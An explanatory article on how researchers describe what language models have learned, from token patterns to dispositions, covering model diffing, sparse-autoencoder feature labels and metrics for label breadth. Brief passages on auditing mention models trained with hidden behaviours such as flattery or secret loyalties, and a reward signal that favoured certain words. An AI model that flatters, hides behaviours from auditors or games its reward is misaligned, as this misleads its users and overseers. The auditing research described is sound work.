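# Choosing the level of abstraction when describing what a language model has learned

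## Token patterns, skills and dispositions: three ways to describe one behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. Developers do not specify most of its behaviour in advance, so researchers have to discover and describe it afterwards. They do this when they label a part of the network, compare a new version of a model with the old one, or audit a model for behaviour it does not disclose. In each case, they can describe the same behaviour in terms close to the literal text or far from it. A description's level of abstraction is its distance from the text, ranging from single tokens to tendencies that show across whole conversations.

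Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a more recent preview on prompts from real users. The share of answers that contained a table rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in the preview. Both versions write tables in Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates columns with pipe characters, so one of the two automatic methods in the comparison reported that the preview used more pipe and hyphen characters. The other reported that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information". A more abstract description could be that the preview has a preference for structured answers, which would also fit its heavier use of headings.

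There are at least three candidate descriptions: the preview uses the pipe character more, it can lay out data in tables, and it prefers structured answers. They lead to different expectations about new inputs. If a user asks for a chain of Unix shell commands, where the pipe character serves a different purpose, someone who knows only the first description will expect more pipes from the preview. The other two give no reason to expect that. If the user wants three phones compared in an app that cannot display tables, the first description doesn't help, but a reader of the third will expect headings or numbered lists. If the user asks for a table, both versions will probably produce one. The stable version already did so in 0.7% of its answers, so "can lay out data in tables" is true of both versions and does not describe a difference between them.

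### Definitions

A token pattern is a description in terms of particular words, characters or formatting, so you can check it with a text search. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the rise in tables with a regular expression, a search formula for strings of characters, without having to judge what the tables were for.

A skill is something the model can do when the task calls for it, whether or not it usually does. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formal version under the name "capability". Draw questions $q$ from a distribution $Q$ and prompt wordings $p$ from a distribution $P$, score each answer with a measure $m$, and take the average. The model has the capability if

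$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed, and if the result survives small changes in wording. The definition also leaves room for latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, as opposed to absent ones, which the model would need further training to acquire.

The average is needed because a single trial is weak evidence for or against a skill. Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a model that fails a test about other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format. The same model may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than the wrong one. Success can also mislead. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language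 Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30, but with 17% accuracy when it was 29. Someone who tested only lists of 30 would have concluded that GPT-4 can count letters, even though it usually failed on lists one letter shorter.

A disposition is what the model tends to do across a range of situations, including some that nobody has yet observed. A list of past cases, however long, is not a disposition, because attributing a disposition to a model also means predicting what it will do in situations that are not on the list.

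Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show how the two notions differ mathematically. They borrow the standard model of a skill from the theory of human testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency (they call it a "propensity") can hurt in both directions, so they give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ and multiply two such curves:

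$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. (The full version also makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals.) Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the sure $10, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so in this scheme a skill is a special case of a tendency, one that a model cannot have too much of.

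Whether a measured tendency should be called a disposition depends on how well it holds across other tasks and prompts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards either extreme of tendencies such as risk aversion. They estimated the strength of each tendency on one benchmark and could then predict behaviour on other tasks, most accurately when they combined tendencies with capabilities. *EigenBench* (2025), however, found that prompts had a large effect when it compared how well models' behaviour fits a set of values. It tested five models under five persona instructions each, including utilitarian, Taoist and corporate ones. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the underlying model explained 21%. Some differences between models persist across prompts, but most of the variation in such a test comes from the instruction, so a claim about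 a disposition should state the conditions under which it holds.

### Why skills do not sit on the same scale

Token patterns and dispositions both describe what a model does, though dispositions are further removed from the text. A skill is something the model could do, and a model may have a skill without the related tendency, or the reverse. The three descriptions therefore do not form a single scale with tokens at the bottom, skills in the middle and dispositions at the top.

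Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It can find the best allocation, and does find it when gender and age play no part, but it has a bias about who should get which responsibility, and so its allocations come out unfair or inefficient. The ability is there and the matching tendency is missing. The reverse case is a model that readily answers questions about things it does not know. It has a strong tendency to pronounce, and no knowledge behind it. (The paper uses the old word ultracrepidarianism for this.)

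Evidence about a model's skills therefore does not establish its dispositions, or vice versa. Writing a persuasive falsehood on request shows that a model has a skill, but not whether it deceives people unasked. A model may also be very good at deception even if it never deceived anyone in a thousand ordinary conversations.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed another set of levels, now well known in cognitive science. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how neurons or circuits carry them out. Ku and colleagues apply all three to language models. Marr's levels sort explanations of a system, and they are independent of the ordering by token pattern, skill and disposition, which sorts descriptions of its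 behaviour. For example, GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 is a narrow fact, close to the text, but Ku and colleagues explain it at the computational level, Marr's highest. Their explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting probable text, and "30" is more common in writing than "29".

### What researchers describe, and with which tools

The smallest thing researchers describe is a feature, an internal quantity that is high on some inputs and low on others. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the activation, and a feature can be a single neuron or a learned direction in these activations. Single neurons are hard to describe because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active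 at once. In automated interpretability, a language model then reads the passages on which a feature is highest and writes a short label for it, such as "references to the 1980s". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work and finds concepts at very different levels of abstraction, from words that begin with "anti-" to grammatical roles and legal terminology.

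The choice of tool affects which of these researchers find. An ordinary SAE works on one token at a time, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a trial of SAEs that work on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one transcript, a model had wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest token-by-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

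Model diffing looks for systematic differences between two models, often the same model before and after further training. It produces hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B". Kempf and colleagues tried two ways to generate them. One compares how often SAE features are active on the two models' answers. The other has a language model read the answers in pairs, note the differences and summarise those that recur. The first method produced the hypothesis about pipe characters, and the second produced the one about organized information.

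Two newer tools turn activations into prose. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that plays Taboo and must lead the user to the word "tree" without using it. From that model's activations, the oracle names both the aim of the game and the secret word. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without questions. One model turns an activation into text, a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the themes of these texts are more trustworthy than their details.

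Auditors look for something larger, a hidden behaviour that the model does not admit to when asked. To test their tools they use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of these, built around 14 behaviours. Some of the behaviours, like flattery, show in many answers, while others, like a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts. The auditing agent is a language model that can chat with the target and choose from a set of further tools. It investigates and then submits ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. That decision requires judgement when a guess and the true answer are at different levels of abstraction.

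### Abstraction, breadth, vagueness and length

People often call a label "too general", which can mean several things. Breadth is the number of cases a description covers, and it varies separately from the level of abstraction. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate each hypothesis's level of abstraction from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (broad tendencies). They also used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a description fits a text, to find which of 500 fresh prompts led the two models to give answers that differed in the behaviour. The hypotheses below concern the two Gemini versions and a small Qwen model after training on risky financial advice.

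| Hypothesis from Kempf and colleagues | Abstraction | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini preview: more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | 1.33 | 9.2% |
| Gemini preview: more section headers and lists | 2.67 | 72.4% |
| Gemini stable: continuous narrative instead of segments | 4.33 | 15.6% |
| Retrained Qwen: much shorter answers | 4.0 | 82.6% |
| Retrained Qwen: unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 5.0 | 3.4% |

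Harmful advice has the highest possible rating but covers the fewest prompts, while headers and lists, which are formatting, cover nearly three quarters of them. The ratings don't track coverage, even though the raters were asked to count wide applicability towards a high score.

A description can be abstract or broad without being faulty, but a vague one is faulty because it fits almost any evidence, so nobody can show that it is false. Kempf and colleagues give the example "Model A produces better responses". The claim that the retrained Qwen model gives much shorter answers is also abstract and broad, but anyone can check it by counting: its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, against 495.8 before the training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes vagueness from hallucination, where an oracle's answer contains false information.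 The distinction is useful because the two need different remedies. A checker can catch a false detail, but has nothing to check in a generic answer until it is made more specific.

Length is the least informative of the four. The hypothesis about pipe characters received the lowest rating in the table, even though in full it is more than twenty words long, since it also explains what the characters are for. The hypothesis about harmful advice is nine words long.

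### What the description is for

No level of abstraction is right for every purpose. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) makes this point about explanations in general, noting that a physician wants to know why a system reached its prediction for one patient, while a scientist wants the overall pattern. Descriptions of learned behaviour serve at least four purposes, and which error to worry about depends on the purpose.

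Someone who wants to predict what a model will do on new inputs most needs a description of the right breadth, because one that is too narrow misses some behaviour and one that is too broad predicts behaviour that doesn't occur. A description that covers more prompts can also be less reliable. The hypothesis that the Gemini preview structures its answers with headings and sections applied to 87.4% of the fresh prompts but identified the right model in only 70.0% of those. The hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4% and was right in 96.5% of those.

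Vague descriptions do the most damage in evaluation and monitoring, which both start from a description of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic pipeline to generate scenarios that should bring out each planted behaviour, and a language model to score the responses from 0 to 10. Nobody could write such a scenario from the description "behaves badly", or decide what should score a 10. The description also has to be specific enough to show testers where to look. Kempf and colleagues examined a model that silently assumes its user is a woman, and judged only 57 of 1,000 ordinary user prompts likely to reveal this. A tester who knows what the assumption is can ask the model what to wear to a wedding. For monitoring, Anthropic uses SAE features as probes on further transcripts. If a label is broader than its feature, people who rely on the probe will think they have covered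 cases that it misses.

A plain token pattern can be the best place to start when tracing a behaviour to its cause in training data, because one can search for it. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage that personality had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. But filtering the data for "goblin" alone would have been too narrow, because mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also spread. Filtering for every animal would have been too broad, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

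Sometimes the more abstract description leads to the cause of a behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led them to faulty training pairs, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

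To judge how severe a behaviour is, readers need a description that makes the harm clear. One SAE-based hypothesis about the retrained Qwen model began with an increase in connecting words, such as "as" and "or", and only then mentioned that they appeared in sentences encouraging harmful or unethical actions. A hurried reader could mistake this for a change in style. The shorter hypothesis, that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, makes the harm clear, but readers could overestimate the problem because it leaves out how rare such advice was. The judge found it on only 3.4% of ordinary prompts.

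## Writing a label for an internal feature

SAEs commonly have between 16,000 and 262,000 features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have another language model, called the explainer, write the labels. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SAE features and released the code as a library named Delphi. How abstract the labels are depends first on the size of the SAE, then on what the explainer reads and the instructions in its prompt.

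### The standard procedure

Paulo and colleagues ran the target model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token. For every feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it was active, and listed the strength of each activation. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read the passages and wrote a short label describing what they had in common. A language model then used the label to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature, and the label's score was the model's accuracy. Labelling a million features this way cost about $200.

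The choice of sample text limits what a label can cover. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B were never active in their sample. That share fell to 1% when they switched to text closer to the SAE's training data. If a feature responds to legal citations in general but the sample contains only patent cases, the explainer has no evidence that the label "patent citations" is too narrow.

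### Strongest examples or the whole range

A feature can be active at many strengths, but the explainer sees only a few dozen passages, and many pipelines choose those with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range, and found that the strongest examples produce concise, specific labels that miss many of the weaker activations. For one feature, the label from the strongest examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The label from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Accuracy at identifying activating passages was 93% with this label and 74% with the narrower one. The second label is broader, but part of it is also closer to the literal text, because a chemical buffer and Buffy are linked by spelling rather than meaning.

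Sampling from the whole range can also fail. Another feature's strongest passages were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 89%. When given passages from the whole range, the explainer missed this pattern and described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

Weak activations tend to be less specific than strong ones, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) observed for features in Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Recent pipelines therefore often include both strong and weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the activation range, while Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, took five from each quarter and no extra ones from the top. The better choice of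 examples depends on how people will use the label. A label based on the strongest examples describes what a monitor will catch if it raises an alarm only at high activations, but is too narrow if any activation counts.

### Context, contrasting examples and the prompt

The length of the passages shown to the explainer limits how abstract a label can be. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which labels features from a variant of the SAE, showed the explainer five tokens on either side of the active one. Eleven tokens are enough to recognise an idiom, but not a habit that runs through a conversation. Paulo and colleagues found that moderate changes in passage length hardly affected the scores, though they expected their 32-token passages to fail for features that depend on longer stretches of text. The features that Anthropic computed over whole turns of conversation, such as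 the one for wrong answers to number puzzles, would need much longer passages.

Contrasting examples show the explainer where a feature is inactive. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Activating passages can correct the second label, since some contain "won't", but only a passage that contains "stop" without activating the feature can rule out the first. The crosscoder study included 15 passages with zero activation alongside the ten with the strongest activation. Passages chosen at random will rarely help, since few of them contain "stop". Near misses, which resemble the activating passages but don't activate the feature, are more informative. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the research programme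 SPAR, built an agent that writes its own near misses. For a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature responded to recorded evidence. There is still little quantitative evidence of how much contrasting examples change the level of abstraction of labels in general.

The wording of the prompt mostly pushes labels towards greater abstraction. Paulo and colleagues told the explainer to be concise, to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens, and not to list alternative interpretations. In their prompt's worked example, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the model answer was "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The instruction in the crosscoder prompt was to give the main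 pattern in fewer than 20 words. With such instructions, a feature with two unrelated triggers is likely to get a label that names only one of them, or a category wide enough to include both. Asking the explainer to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. EleutherAI found that it led to vaguer labels because the explainer focused on irrelevant details, and Paulo and colleagues later found almost no effect on scores.

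A stronger model can write more specific labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The small model GPT-4o mini had written the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions" for a feature that responds to the programming language Dart. A text about web pages written from that label did not activate the feature at all. Across two layers of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the default labels activated the right feature 21% and 28% of the time. For labels by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were about 39% and 49%. The gains were smaller on Gemma 2 27B, and in one of its layers GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than the default ones.

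Paulo and colleagues, in contrast, found little difference between labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and those written by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the disagreement may come from the studies' different tests. The label "programming" is specific enough for picking out passages about Dart from random web text, but not for writing one.

He and colleagues also trained an explainer directly on this kind of feedback. It proposed several labels for a feature, another model wrote texts from each, and training favoured the label whose texts produced the highest activation. This discourages labels that are too broad but does little against labels that are too narrow. Only the single highest activation counts, so a label that names just the strongest trigger can get the highest possible score.

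Feldhus and Kopf ask whether explainers also favour simple labels, such as names of cities, and miss relational ones, such as agreement between subject and verb. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to label a feature directly from its vector, with existing Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. A model trained this way will also learn the usual level of abstraction of those labels, so any bias in them can spread.

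### What triggers a feature and what it makes the model say

The labels so far have described the text that triggers a feature. But a feature also changes what the model writes next, and a label can describe that effect instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active in sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model more likely to produce words related to war. A label based only on the triggering text or only on the effect would miss that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

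They tested two ways of finding a feature's effect. The cheaper one takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and applies the last step of the language model, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Here $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ rescales the vector before the matrix $W_U$ produces the scores. The explainer then summarises the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The other method holds the feature at a high value while the model processes random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

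Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary input-based ones on more than 12,000 features from four models. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge used the label to pick which of three sets of generated text was produced with the feature amplified. Input-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two usually improved both results. For features in the model's main stream of activations, even the best combinations passed the output test only about 66% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

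They also read the two labels side by side for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the input-based and output-based label | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Output-based label is more general | 23% |
| Different aspects that can be combined | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In nearly a quarter of cases, the same feature had accurate labels at two levels of abstraction. Part of this difference may come from the form of evidence the method uses rather than from the feature. An explainer given a list of tokens without context is more likely to name a category, while one given whole passages can include details from them.

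A feature's inputs can also be harder to summarise than its outputs. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no clear pattern. It promoted "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. A label based on this feature's inputs would be a list of assorted tokens, while "promotes female pronouns" is short and easy to test.

Output-based labels can help even when no input is known to activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never been active in a large body of text and built prompts from the tokens those features affect. The prompts activated 62% of such features in the main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers, the blocks that transform each token's activation separately. The method can describe only what tokens can express, and a feature that tracks a token's position in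 the text, for example, may have no natural description in words.

### How often labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They wanted a label to cover most of a feature's activations (including weaker ones and edge cases), have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the output, and be no longer than two short sentences. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

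| Class of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described inputs when the feature is about outputs | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges |

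The classes overlap more than the table suggests. The 89-word label was technically correct, but it listed individual tokens when a more general description, dates and times in formal event announcements, needed only 14 words. The label about short substrings was too general. Language models process text in tokens and often have trouble identifying individual letters, so the explainer missed a simple spelling pattern.

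The 38% figure is a rough estimate. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%, and the sample covers only one layer of one small model. The result also depends on the criteria, since someone who needs only input-based labels would not count the seven in the second row as failures.

Other studies have found similar errors. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" but was labelled just "belt". That label is close to the text but still too broad, because it also covers belts that hold up trousers. Kim and colleagues sort such errors by what the explainer overlooked. A label has "missed syntax" if it leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, and "missed context" if it leaves out the topic, domain or tone. One of the three experts who used their tool said that surface patterns were easier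 to overlook than patterns of meaning.

Some features have no clean pattern to describe, so better labels can't fix every case. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts judged that the feature had no coherent pattern in 61 cases and that the label had missed a pattern in only 20. These numbers are not typical rates, because the tool deliberately showed the experts ambiguous features. A feature may also respond to only some of the cases that its label covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which did not activate on any of the new passages written to activate them. Three of them may have failed to activate because the trigger came right at the start of the passage. The labels of the other five may describe the known examples well but be too broad to predict what the features respond to in new text.

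### Semantic regexes

Labels written in ordinary prose are hard to compare by level of abstraction. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead had the explainer write labels in a small formal language that resembles regular expressions but can also refer to meaning.

| Building block | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
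| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | A category of meaning | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only in a certain setting | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |

Labels can join these blocks in sequence, offer alternatives or mark a part as optional. For example, one GPT-2 feature responds to variants of the phrase "expected to", written in the language as `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. The ordinary label also included a claim that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction about future events. This extra detail makes the label more abstract than the feature supports, because the feature is also highly active in a sentence about someone who doesn't know what the phrase means.

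The formal labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 139 for labels from a Delphi-style prompt. They were also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues gave the explainer different samples of passages for the same feature, it wrote an identical formal label 33.6% of the time, while the Delphi-style prompt never produced the same label twice.

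Researchers can also use the building blocks to measure the level of many labels at once. Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 features in every layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. In early layers, many labels consisted of a single block. In later layers, labels needed more blocks on average and joined them more often, and fields became more common while lexemes became rarer. Features therefore seem to become more complex and more abstract with depth, as earlier research using other methods found.

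The level measured here partly reflects the choice to show the explainer only the ten strongest passages for each feature. The language also describes patterns in text and can't express a feature's effect on the output, let alone a disposition. Short labels can leave out too much. If a feature that responds to names such as Taylor Swift is labeled `[:field musician:]`, a reader could wrongly expect "guitarist" to activate it.

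### How the size of the SAE sets the level

Before the explainer reads any passages, researchers choose how many features the SAE will have, which affects how finely it divides the model's activations. A small SAE might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra, calculus and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Paulo and colleagues saw a sign of it when they ran the same text through two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. About 10% of features in the SAE with 16,000 features were active fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in the one with 131,000, which suggests that the larger SAE had learned more specialised features. They also found that labels score higher in larger SAEs. Narrow features may just be easier to describe, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that larger SAEs divide the activations at a better level.

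Features don't always split along sensible boundaries. In Kim and colleagues' study, one feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. A general feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where a more specific feature is active instead.

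The way researchers train SAEs encourages absorption. A common training loss adds the error in rebuilding the activation $x$ to a penalty on the strengths $f_i$ of the active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Suppose the activation for "state" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with sta" and one for the word's meaning. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, both have strength 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a single "state" feature that includes the spelling information, and the general "begins with sta" feature can fail to activate on that word.

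The explainer will probably miss this gap, because it is given only passages in which the general feature is active. Kim and colleagues point out that the labels of such features can look accurate separately, and that the gap appears only when someone compares the two. The experts assigned this fault to between 18 and 57 of 16,384 features, although a classifier trained on fewer than 80 hand-labelled pairs made most of the decisions. A rare gap still matters if it affects a common case. For example, anyone who used the first feature to find words beginning with "sta" would miss every occurrence of "state".

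Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to keep the general features intact. Each SAE contains several dictionaries of features, nested like Russian dolls. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries, so the smallest one has to reconstruct every activation as well as it can on its own. If the "sta" feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "state" feature isn't, the error increases when the "sta" feature fails to fire on "state". The small dictionaries tend to learn general concepts, and the larger ones add specific concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly less accurate reconstruction.

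A better SAE might still not reveal one correct set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Adding some features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. But the features of a large SAE were not all basic units, because many of them broke down into simpler parts when the researchers trained a second SAE on their directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, separated into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers recommend choosing an SAE size that suits the task. "Einstein" and "scientist" can both be accurate labels for what a model represents, and which one a researcher writes depends partly on the size of the SAE.

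## Testing whether a label is too broad or too narrow

Checking a label's breadth means comparing the inputs it fits with the inputs on which the feature is active. A label is too broad if it fits many inputs on which the feature is inactive, and too narrow if the feature is active on many inputs that the label doesn't fit. A label can also be both. Most published scores reduce this comparison to a single number, and some can detect only one of the two faults.

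### Six images and four labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron in a vision model that is active only on pets. Their test set has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Let $a$ be a list with a 1 for each image that activates the neuron and a 0 for each one that doesn't, so $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. Let $c$ be a similar list for the label, with a 1 wherever the label fits. For "dog", $c = (1,0,1,0,0,0)$, and for "animal" it is all ones. Then

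$$\text{recall} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\|a\|_1} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\|c\|_1} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\|a\|_1 + \|c\|_1 - a \cdot c}$$

where $a \cdot c$ counts the images that are in both sets, and $\|a\|_1$ and $\|c\|_1$ count the ones in each list. Recall is the share of activating images that the label fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

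The label "animal" fits all six images, including the three that activate the neuron, so its recall is 3/3, its precision is 3/6, and its IoU is 3/(3 + 6 − 3).

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three metrics, only intersection over union (IoU) is highest for "pet" alone. Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't show that "animal" is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't show that "dog" and "cat" are too narrow.

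Papers differ in what they call precision and recall. Some researchers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, instead of treating the label as a prediction about the neuron, and this swaps the two terms. In a common kind of human evaluation, raters look at the inputs with the highest activations and say whether the label fits them. A well-known vision paper from 2015 called the result precision, but under the definitions above it is recall, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score.

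### Two checks on the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that any scoring metric should pass. Both start from a label that is correct for a neuron or other unit, and damage it at random. The missing labels test makes it too narrow by changing each 1 in $c$ to a 0 with probability one half. The extra labels test makes it too broad by changing each 0 to a 1 with probability

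$$\frac{\|c\|_1}{n - \|c\|_1}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, so that the label fits about twice as many inputs as before. If $\tilde{c}$ is the damaged list and $s$ the metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change in score for unit $k$ is

$$\Delta s(k) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(a_k, \tilde{c}) - s(a_k, c)\,]$$

A good metric should give the damaged label a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 metrics on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their label perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

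| Result | Metrics | Missing labels test | Extra labels test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Favour narrow labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Favour broad labels | Balanced accuracy, recall, AUC, correlation and rank correlation on top-and-random samples | 98.7% | 53.7% |
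| Fail both | Accuracy, rank correlation | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC | 95.9% | 58.8% |

The percentages are for the first metric in each row, on real units. F1 combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. AUC is the probability that the label's score is higher for a random activating input than for a random inactive one. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The "inverse" versions swap the roles of the unit and the label.

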